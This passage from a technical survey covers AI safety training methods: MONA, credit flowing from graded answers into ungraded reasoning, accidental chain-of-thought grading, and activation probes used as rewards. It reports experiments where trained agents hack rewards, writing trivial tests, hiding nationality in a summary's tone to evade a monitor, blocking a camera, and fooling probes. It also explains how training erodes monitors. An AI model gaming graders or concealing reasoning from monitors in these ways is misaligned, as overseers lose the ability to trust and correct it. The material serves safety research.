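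Cutting the episodes also reduces gradient variance, just as on-policy distillation is less noisy when it ignores later tokens. In an episode of 50 steps with independent and equally noisy rewards, the variance is about 25 times smaller than under ordinary training without discounting. But the later rewards may contain most of the evidence about whether a step was useful, and the overseer's approval has to replace that evidence. If the overseer is consistently wrong about a step, lower variance makes the policy learn the mistake faster.

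David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that MONA may also reduce the amount of data needed. In some experiments the agent needed less data because it found good first steps more easily under MONA and then explored from there. Lindner expects that producing the approval will still be expensive.

### Which consequences receive credit

Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* connects limits on credit with what a trained system tries to influence. Practitioners usually divide experience into episodes and assume that the rewards in one episode do not depend on actions in another, so an action gets no credit for what happens after its episode ends. Demski conjectures, without claiming a high probability, that every learning method has some limit of this kind, and that training therefore encourages only partial agency, in which a system pursues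 some consequences of its actions and ignores others. MONA relies only on the narrower point that a training update cannot reinforce an action for a consequence it leaves out.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this point with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing and that thing affects a reward in the objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this holds for every later state and reward, but under MONA it holds only for the state that the overseer judges, the immediate reward and the approval. MONA therefore gives the agent no incentive to prepare a hack that raises later rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

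The proof concerns what training rewards, which may differ from a model's own goals. A model that already has other goals could still plan ahead, or use a single step to commit itself to a course of action in later steps, and Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against either.

### Three test environments

In the main comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards, including the scores for intermediate steps, and differed only in how far credit could flow between steps. Adding process rewards is therefore not enough to prevent multi-step hacking if training still optimises their sum.

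The first environment implements the test-writing example. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a fixed copy of the same model rated its tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model was already too good at such problems to show any improvement, so the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer.

Both agents improved at first. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent's tests already contained only single words, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on tests that neither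 agent had seen.

The second environment uses invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, predicts the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. The agent first summarises the application, and a monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The agent then decides from the summary alone, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Without nationality, the best possible average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

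The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, although the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, making the same income and expenses sound reassuring for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

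Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries also swayed an untrained copy of the model, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agent became better at reading its own hints, and the summaries worked less well on the untrained copy. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so pressure from the monitor may not have caused the hiding.

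The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent gets the most reward by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in and then pushing in the first. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA learned to push in a single box. To check that MONA does more than steer exploration away from the hack, the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the policy unlearned the behaviour in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

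These experiments are good evidence that credit from later rewards caused the hacks. They are much weaker evidence of how much MONA reduces performance. Models trained with MONA got less of the measured reward, but the researchers had built the environments so that the extra reward came from behaviour they didn't want. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, while developers now train agents on tasks with a hundred or more turns. Lindner told Filan that the team had begun with more complex settings, but that training language models over many turns was still too difficult at the time.

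Filan also asked why MONA produced thorough tests. If the rater scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score the same in the first step. Lindner agreed, and thought the rater probably favoured thorough tests slightly, as a human would. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests, but the overseer still has to reward thorough ones.

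### Judging an email before the reply

Safety researchers had argued about myopic training for years before the MONA experiments. One of their examples was an agent that sends an email. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give the email a reward of zero, wait for the reply, and reward the agent if the reply shows that the email worked. The algorithm then passes credit back to the email. A myopic overseer has to score the email when the agent sends it, which means guessing how the recipient will react.

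Critics argued that this shifts the hard part of the problem from the agent to the overseer. People can often tell whether a result is good without knowing which steps led to it, especially when the strategy is new. To give useful approval, the overseer would have to predict the result of each step and judge how good it would be. Waiting to see the actual result would be easier and more accurate.

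The overseer could wait for the reply before approving or disapproving of each earlier step. This recovers the missing information, but the overseer is then passing credit backwards just as the algorithm would have. If ten steps together mislead the overseer into liking the result, all ten will receive high approval.

Critics also pointed out that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action a in situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows. A trainer can turn the approval into an ordinary reward:

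r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

When these rewards are added up over an episode, each subtracted term cancels the approval of the best action at the next step. The total is highest if the agent takes the most approved action at every step, which is also what myopic training aims for. Defenders accepted this but saw no reason to make the conversion, since approval already assigns the credit and the algorithm would have to work it out again afterward.

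The main defence of MONA was that small errors in a person's approval are likely to do less harm than small errors in a reward. No trainer can wait a hundred years to score an action, so either a person or the optimisation process has to predict long-term effects. If optimisation does it, a small error in the reward can let a disastrous plan earn a high reward, and training will search for that plan. A small error in approval is more likely to favour a slightly worse step. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points, which a person judging each move would not have approved. Critics replied that a person watching closely could also have corrected the reward.

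Critics and defenders agreed that they differed over how an overseer can judge actions. Critics thought that people could judge an action only by predicting its consequences, at least on tasks that demand new strategies. Defenders thought that people often judge by habits and rules instead, and that the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for instance if it were a team of copies of the agent. Neither side expected myopic training to produce a model that thinks only one step ahead.

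Filan put another objection to Lindner, from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. Suppose a model writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner conceded that MONA would reward a policy like this, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Filan concluded that the danger is greatest with an overseer who can foresee the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to give extra approval, and one who foresees both would refuse it.

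### When outcomes leak into approval

Farquhar and colleagues produced this kind of failure in the loan environment. They replaced the rater with a frozen model that read each summary and made the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model reacted to it.

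This rules out some of the best ways of assigning credit to individual steps. VinePPO, for example, scores a step in a mathematics solution by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer. Using such a score in MONA would bring back the incentive for any hidden plan that the continuations can complete.

In Farquhar and colleagues' account, the safest form of approval has the overseer judge whether a step would help the overseer finish the task without the agent, but this excludes any plan the overseer could not carry out. They expect the overseer will often do better to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues. The overseer could consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the step without knowing why. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole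 episode and scores each step by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from a trained model in place of a perfect overseer. Two classifiers estimated the chances that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval. The first two rows of the table come from data that the original researchers released, and the third from Heath's best run:

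| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or to exploit the classifiers.

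### How much capability MONA gives up

In theory, MONA can do better than the people who oversee it. Suppose the approval equals the reward an expert would earn after the agent's action. The action with the highest r_I + r_A is then the best next move if the expert takes over afterwards. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, an agent that chooses this action at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert, while perfect imitation would only match the expert.

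Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy, as measured by the reward, if the approval equals the future reward under that policy. If blocking a camera earns reward, this approval will favour the first step towards blocking it. The approval that makes MONA as capable as ordinary training therefore also makes it as prone to reward hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with move 37 from the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example too pessimistic because experts took the move seriously once they saw it, and people can look about ten moves ahead to understand many of the new openings that programs have found. Lindner agreed that an agent trained with MONA might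 become much better than humans, because judging a move is easier than inventing it. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and seeing how far it could surpass that player.

A trainer can recover some capability by letting credit flow over a short horizon of a few steps. Unlike discounting, this gives rewards within the horizon their full weight and cuts off all later ones. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent finish the task when the approval was noisy, but it also made hacking more common. The researchers also replaced the two solid boxes with four partly transparent ones and varied how many of them it took to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the hack appeared. Rewards beyond the horizon still have an indirect effect, because they train the agent's later actions, and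 those actions affect the rewards within the horizon.

Making each step longer has a similar effect. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. For instance, an overseer might judge the agent's approach one hour into a day-long research task. MONA does not prevent hacks within a step. In the coding environment, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long programs.

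In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable.

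## Rewards on answers that also change the reasoning

MONA stops credit from flowing between the steps of a task, but a single response from a language model can also contain two steps, the reasoning and the answer. Many developers grade only the answer so that the reasoning stays informative to a reader. When OpenAI let a monitor read a programming agent's reasoning as well as its actions, the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

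If no grader sees the model's reasoning, the model can't earn a reward just by making the reasoning look good. The reward for the answer still changes the reasoning, because the reasoning comes before the answer and shares the credit for it, and because the same weights produce both.

### One reward in two sums

Suppose a grader scores only the finished answer, as in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), giving it a task reward r and subtracting a penalty P for something undesirable in it. With S(t) again standing for the gradient of the log-probability of token t, and leaving out the baseline, the policy gradient is the average of

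(r − P) × [sum of S(t) over reasoning tokens] + (r − P) × [sum of S(t) over answer tokens]

The grader computes P from the answer alone, but P multiplies both sums. The reasoning affects the answer, so the exact gradient of the expected reward has to include that effect.

In an invented example, a model's reasoning expresses doubt about a result half the time. After doubtful reasoning, the answer contains a hedge such as "probably" 80% of the time, and after confident reasoning 20% of the time. The grader dislikes hedges and subtracts 1 for each answer that contains one. The average push from this penalty on the logit for doubtful reasoning is

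0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.2) = −0.15

The average push on the logit for hedging is −0.08 after each kind of reasoning, so the penalty acts more strongly on the doubt, which no grader saw, than on the hedge. If doubt had no effect on hedging, the average push on doubt would be zero.

Doubt might also be useful. If it leads the model to check its work and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the task reward pushes doubt up by 0.025, leaving a total of −0.125. Training then at first makes doubt rarer, even though it improves the answers.

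The two sums also help explain why R1-Zero's reasoning could mix languages. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the only constraint on reasoning tokens trained this way is that they help produce the final answer.

Some terms in the training objective apply directly to the reasoning. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model applies to every token, so it contributes to the sum over reasoning tokens whatever the answer's grade. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit their graders. They found that the reasoning matched the behaviour in the run without this penalty but not in the run with it, though two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference.

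### Updates to shared weights

Suppose the trainer removes P from the sum over reasoning tokens. The penalty on an answer token a still changes the weights by −η × P × S(a), where η is the step size. For a small step, the log-probability of a reasoning token z changes by about

−η × P × [S(z) · S(a)]

The dot product S(z) · S(a) measures how much the two tokens depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is positive, making the answer token less likely also makes the reasoning token less likely. For example, a model probably uses many of the same weights to write "I'm not sure" in its reasoning and in its answer. If the dot product is zero, the reasoning token's probability does not change, to a first approximation. If it is negative, the reasoning token becomes more likely.

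Researchers have observed that reinforcement learning on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is short for chain of thought). Anthropic acknowledged in an April 2026 risk update that training could influence its models' reasoning indirectly through generalisation, even without an incentive for the reasoning to look a certain way.

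### Separating the reasoning from the answer

In November 2025, Drori and colleagues proposed two remedies: applying the penalty only to answer tokens, and using separate models for the reasoning and the answer. The equations show that these remedies block different effects:

| Training | Penalty credited to reasoning tokens | Answer updates change the reasoning model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| One model, penalty on all tokens | yes | yes |
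| One model, penalty on answer tokens only | no | yes |
| Separate models, penalty on all tokens | yes | no |
| Separate models, penalty on answer tokens only | no | no |

With separate models for the reasoning and the answer, S(z) and S(a) involve different parameters, so their dot product is zero. But if the reasoning model trains on r − P, it still learns to write reasoning that leads to unpenalised answers. Removing P from its reward stops this, though the model still needs the task reward r to learn to reason better. This approach requires training and running two models.

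Restricting the penalty to answer tokens is cheaper, but it can make the penalty less effective. In the example, the push on hedging stays at −0.08 after each kind of reasoning, and the only push on doubt is the +0.025 from the task reward. Suppose that doubtful reasoning leads to a hedge 99.9% of the time. The model then almost never samples an unhedged answer after expressing doubt, and the push on hedging there shrinks to about −0.0005. Ordinary training would reduce the hedging quickly by removing the doubt. With the restricted penalty, the answers may keep being penalized for a long time, so a developer has to accept worse scores or find another way to make unhedged answers common enough to reinforce.

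The restricted update is also no longer the gradient of r − P. It trains the reasoning to increase r and the answer to increase r − P, and these objectives conflict when the reasoning that most improves accuracy also makes the penalty more likely.

### A separate reward for a report on the answer

A trainer can also leave the reasoning alone and ask the model to write about its answer afterward. In OpenAI's work on confessions (December 2025), the model writes an honesty report, which is rewarded separately from the main answer. If the two rewards were added together, the report could get credit for an answer it didn't help produce, and the answer could get credit for being easy to report on.

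*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) tested such a separation on a simpler kind of report. A model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. The variable c is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The solution's tokens get an advantage based on c alone, and the confidence report's tokens get one based on −(q − c)², which is highest on average when q equals the true chance of being correct. An existing method, RLCR, adds the two terms into a single reward, c − (q − c)², and applies it to every token.

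The sum happens to work well with this penalty. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never less than the zero it would get for refusing to answer and reporting zero confidence. Pavlenko and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty, which likewise rewards honest reports. When they added it to the reward for correctness, the model often stopped answering and reported extremely low confidence. This happened because refusing has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. At p = 0.3, for example, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while refusing still gets about zero.

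Separate rewards remove this incentive because refusing no longer increases the solution's reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the logarithmic penalty and separate rewards reached 76.7% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after 1,024 steps. After 512 steps it was only at 69.7%, compared with 75.1% for the version with the squared penalty.

Separating the rewards makes it harder to choose a baseline for the report. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and every report gives a confidence of 0.25. The reports on correct solutions score −0.5625 and the others −0.0625, so the group mean is −0.1875. Subtracting this mean gives identical reports advantages of −0.375 and +0.125, because some followed correct solutions and others followed incorrect ones. Pavlenko and colleagues instead average only over reports that follow solutions with the same outcome, which makes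 all eight advantages zero. However, if only one solution in a group is correct, its report is compared only with itself and provides no signal.

They compared the methods on MATH500 with a model of 3 billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Reward and baseline for the report | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single combined reward (RLCR) | 68.7% | 0.059 |
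| Separate, mean of reports with the same outcome | 67.9% | 0.030 |
| Separate, group mean | 66.4% | 0.069 |
| Separate, mean of the whole batch | 66.2% | 0.078 |
| Separate, no baseline | 66.1% | 0.099 |

The best version with separate rewards halved the calibration error and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. But on harder competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had a lower calibration error with the combined reward (0.092) than with separate rewards (0.126).

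The last four rows also suggest that training the report affects the solution through their shared weights. Those four versions credit the solution's tokens by the same rule and differ only in the report's baseline, yet accuracy ranges from 66.1% to 67.9%. With the larger model, changing that baseline from the group mean to the same-outcome mean raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.1%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but noisy updates to the report would probably disturb the weights that also generate the solution.

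An honesty report has the same weakness. Rewarding the report separately removes the incentive to defend an answer because it scored well. But training the model to make its answers sound convincing can still change how it writes the report, and the report may also repeat a mistake from the earlier reasoning. The method needs clear boundaries between the pieces of text and a grader that can tell whether the report is true. Pavlenko and colleagues could check the report's truth automatically for mathematics answers.

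### Masks in supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, leaving some tokens out of the update is routine. *CODEBLOCK* (2026) writes the loss with a mask m(t) that is 1 for tokens to learn from and 0 for the rest:

loss = −[sum of m(t) × log p(t)] / [sum of m(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability the model assigns to token t, given all the tokens before it. The masked tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking everything except the assistant's response, because the model should learn to answer questions rather than write them. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes masking user instructions and control tokens for a similar reason when training the Bielik language model.

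These masks discard little useful information because the masked text, such as the user's question, comes from the dataset and contains no choices by the model to credit. Masking sampled reasoning, however, discards evidence about which reasoning works. *Why2Speak* (2026) still masks such reasoning when training a model to decide whether to intervene. It keeps the model's own reasoning in the context but excludes it from the loss, training the model only on the final decision. It uses only reasoning that the model wrote before this training and that led to the right decision, so that the model does not learn from explanations made up to fit a known answer.

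Even then, the mask prevents only direct training of the reasoning. Gradients from the decision still pass through the network's computations at the masked positions, and the weights they update also produce the next chain of reasoning.

Some methods supervise the answer and reinforce the reasoning in one update. If y* is the reference answer to question x and z is a sampled chain of reasoning, a trainer can maximise the average of log p(y* given x, z). The gradient is the average of

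log p(y* given x, z) × ∇log p(z given x) + ∇log p(y* given x, z)

The first term is a score-function gradient that rewards the reasoning according to how likely it makes the reference answer. The second is the ordinary supervised gradient for the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives a general version of this split that also covers rewards such as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) compares several such methods by the weights they give the two terms. Replacing the grade with a label makes the answer's signal exact, but the reasoning still gets its credit from the answer unless the trainer sets the weight on the first term to zero.

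A faulty mask can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a dataset meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. Each example contained the bad behaviour, written in advance, followed by the report. A bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, so the model learned to engage in the behaviour as well as to report it. It was about twice as likely to continue harmful text written in advance as its own words as an earlier model was at a comparable stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before it had introduced the dataset.

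### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers sometimes expose reasoning to grading when they intend to leave it ungraded. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were graphical interface use, office work, and a few science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

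According to Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the error affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also admits in the report that it had more than once believed nearly all the leaks were fixed, then discovered others. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the leaks had substantially reduced how well a monitor could use that reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

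OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores. OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, mostly agreed that substantial harm was unlikely, but noted that a small effect on scores can add up over a very large training run.

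Redwood made a rough estimate by assuming that the effect of training grows in proportion to the reasoning's influence on the reward. If the run had 10 trillion tokens, 1.5% of them were affected, and the reasoning changed the verdict in up to 1% of those cases, the effect would equal that of grading the reasoning on up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's own experiments with larger numbers of affected samples produced little change in the properties they measured. Redwood considers this good evidence about those properties, but rare statements about a model's aims might respond differently, and a general score could miss that.

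Checking for direct exposure is fairly easy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the reward changes. It also suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. But an earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same sample would have at most about a 1% chance of including one.

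These checks would not detect credit that reaches the reasoning through the answer. They change the reasoning while holding the answer fixed, which removes this effect, so a reward function can pass them and still train the reasoning. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic's models do not strongly separate reasoning from output and sometimes think in the output, where graders see it. Redwood thinks the accidental leaks are not the main cause.

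Redwood expects such pressure to affect mostly the thoughts a model doesn't need to write down. Hard problems that take many steps still depend on written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which suggests that the model relied on the readable content of its reasoning for those problems. Short decisions are less protected from this pressure, because a model may be able to make them without writing anything about them. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, so a habit of leaving such thoughts out could pass to new models even if no grader saw their reasoning.

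## Probes of a model's internal state used as a training signal

If a model leaves a thought out of its reasoning but still acts on it, a grader that reads only text will miss it. The model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes, may still carry a trace of the thought, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for such traces. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

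s = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, c is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A developer fits w and c to labelled examples, such as true and false claims. In that case, the reading s is the probe's estimate of the probability that a new claim is false.

Probes take little compute to run and need few labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a small model scored 0.81 out of 1 after training on 100 questions and 0.83 after training on 1,000. The paper then uses such a probe as a reward. But developers also want to monitor finished models with probes, and training a model on a probe's readings may make probes useless for that.

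### Three ways to use the reading

A developer can add the reading to a differentiable loss, L + λs, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the activations is

λ s(1 − s) w

Backpropagation carries this gradient to every weight that affects the probed layer, so the update contains the exact direction in activation space that lowers the reading. Suppose the layer has 4,000 activations, w has length 1, and the sum inside σ is 3, so that the reading is 95%. Shifting the activations by 6 units against w lowers the reading to 5% and changes nothing in the 3,999 directions perpendicular to w. If later layers can get the same information from those directions, the model may behave exactly as before. The penalty would also fall if the model changed its behaviour, but the loss does not favour either solution.

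The reading can instead enter the reward. With r for the task reward and y for a sampled answer, the update follows

(r − λs) ∇log p(y)

This formula does not contain w. It makes answers with low readings more likely, whatever caused the low reading.

There is a complication when the probe reads the policy's own activations, because these depend on the policy's weights as well as on the text. The exact gradient of the average reading then has two terms:

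∇E[s] = E[ s ∇log p(y) ] + E[ ∇s with the text y held fixed ]

Reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The second term, which the differentiable loss follows, is the gradient through the probe. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, its reading depends only on the text, so the second term is zero and the policy can change its score only by writing something different. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that reward alone can still weaken a probe on the policy's own activations, though dropping flagged answers kept the probe's readings steadier than penalising them.

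The third use is as a baseline. The probe predicts the reward, and the trainer subtracts the prediction b:

(r − b) ∇log p(y)

This baseline does not depend on the action, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged, and training does not reward the policy for altering the probe's reading. That independence is easy to lose because the most informative activations come from the answer itself. Using them turns the effective reward into r − b(y), which favours answers whose reward the probe underestimates. In the ten-option example, if the probe predicts 0.8 after the correct option and 0.1 after any wrong one, the average push on the correct logit falls from 0.09 to 0.027.

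Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, avoid this by sampling two answers to each question and predicting each answer's baseline from the activations of the other. Their probe is a linear regression that they keep updating during training. It replaces both the value network of PPO and the large groups of GRPO, and the smaller groups bring a benefit of their own. Write N for the total number of answers in a batch, m for the number per question, W for the gradient variance among answers to the same question and Q for the variance between questions. With baselines of equal quality, the variance of the batch's gradient is

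(W + mQ) / N

If W is 4 and Q is 1, going from two answers per question to eight doubles the variance, because the batch covers a quarter as many questions.

Across 17 benchmarks, the method scored on average 1.35 points higher than DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, with one model and 1.96 points higher with another. In a separate mathematics test, the score fell from 50.1 to 40.7 when Choi and colleagues took the baseline from the same answer instead of the other answer.

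### A probe that worked until it became the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, compares using a probe as the reward with using it as the baseline. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and a single task, combining a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They ran only the reward version, and their case for the baseline is theoretical.

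At first, the probe had an AUC of 0.98, meaning it had a 98% chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Training with the probe's score as the reward raised that score from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 updates, but accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

In a second run, from a different starting model, the policy learned to write every answer with at least three of seven stylistic features, such as numbered steps and the phrase "the answer is". Only 15% of answers from a model trained on checked correctness had that many. Correct answers in the probe's training data often had these features, so the probe had partly learned to recognise the style. The probe read a copy of the model that was refreshed after each round, but permanently freezing that copy would probably not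 have helped, because the policy exploited the probe through the text it wrote.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also multiplied the probe's reading by a score for checked correctness, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. Accuracy then stayed at about the level of ordinary training. This method requires a way to check answers, and developers who can do that have less need of a probe.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

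The best-known success in using a probe as a reward comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter model, to make fewer false factual claims (*Features as Rewards*).

To label training data for the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract claims from Gemma's answers and verify them with web searches. They then fitted the probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with the researchers' estimate of about $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

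The system works in four steps:

1. One probe marks the stretches of text that contain a factual claim.
2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. When that estimate is high enough, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the model writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions, or a fourth scores corrections, by the probability that the response properly deals with the false claim.

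The reward is the last probe's reading multiplied by two scores that the original Gemma assigns from the text, one for whether the response is legible and one for whether it is on topic. Another term keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, because retracting a claim is easier than finding the right fact.

During training, the reward probes use the frozen original model's activations as it processes the policy's text. No gradient passes through the probes, and a change in the policy's own activations does not affect the reward unless it changes the text. However, the original model's activations may reveal different information about the text than the policy's own would. This difference matters little for a false birth date but would matter more for deception, because the frozen model might process a convincing lie much as it processes a true statement.

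On 999 new prompts, hallucinations fell by 58% with the full system, which samples 32 responses to each flagged claim and chooses among them using the reward probes. Training the policy accounts for only part of this:

| Source of the reduction | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in the text lead to fewer false claims later in it | 35% |
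| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13% |

With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model already had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so a little over half of the headline reduction was available without reinforcement learning. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement in the first row did not come from saying less. The two models' scores on standard benchmarks were also about the same.

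Gemini also graded the final results, so they are a fair check on whether the policy had learned to fool the probes. Unlike the Stanford policy, it had not done so to any great extent. The two projects differ in too many ways to explain the different outcomes, including model size, probe type and the extra scores in the reward.

### Evidence that the probe still works

Goodfire hopes to use the same probes for training and for monitoring afterwards. At test time, the probes read the trained policy's own activations, because running a second model would double the memory needed. On these activations, 85% of the claims that the detection probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. But training never rewarded the policy for lowering the detection probes' readings.

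The reward probes are a harder test, because training did optimise their readings. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 responses, first with activations from the original model and then with those from the trained policy. The success rate was about the same in both cases, but they ran this comparison on only one trained model.

The results in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* support the claim that real corrections were easier to learn than text that fools the probes, at least over 360 updates. Prasad and colleagues accept that this may change with further optimisation, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". Goodfire also concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations, but the experiment does not quite show this. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the policy got no reward for changing its own representations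 and had no reason to try.

Choosing the best of 32 responses also tests only the order of the probe's scores, whereas a monitor with a fixed threshold would start to fail if all the scores shifted. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning that did not target a probe. A probe fitted before training gave positive scores to problems with a derivable answer and negative scores to those without one. After training, it still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 across ten runs, but the average score of the underivable problems was now between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the original threshold of zero.

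A probe may also keep working after training because training hardly changed the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the available reinforcement-trained versions of its models had almost the same activations as the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, where 1 means an identical direction. The researchers excluded these versions because testing a probe on nearly unchanged models would not show whether it keeps working when a model changes. A probe that works after a short training run is therefore weak evidence that it would work after a long one.

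### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested both backpropagating a loss through a probe and a method that uses only the probe's scores. They trained Gemma-3-1B and fitted each probe to 500 of the model's responses, which a text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

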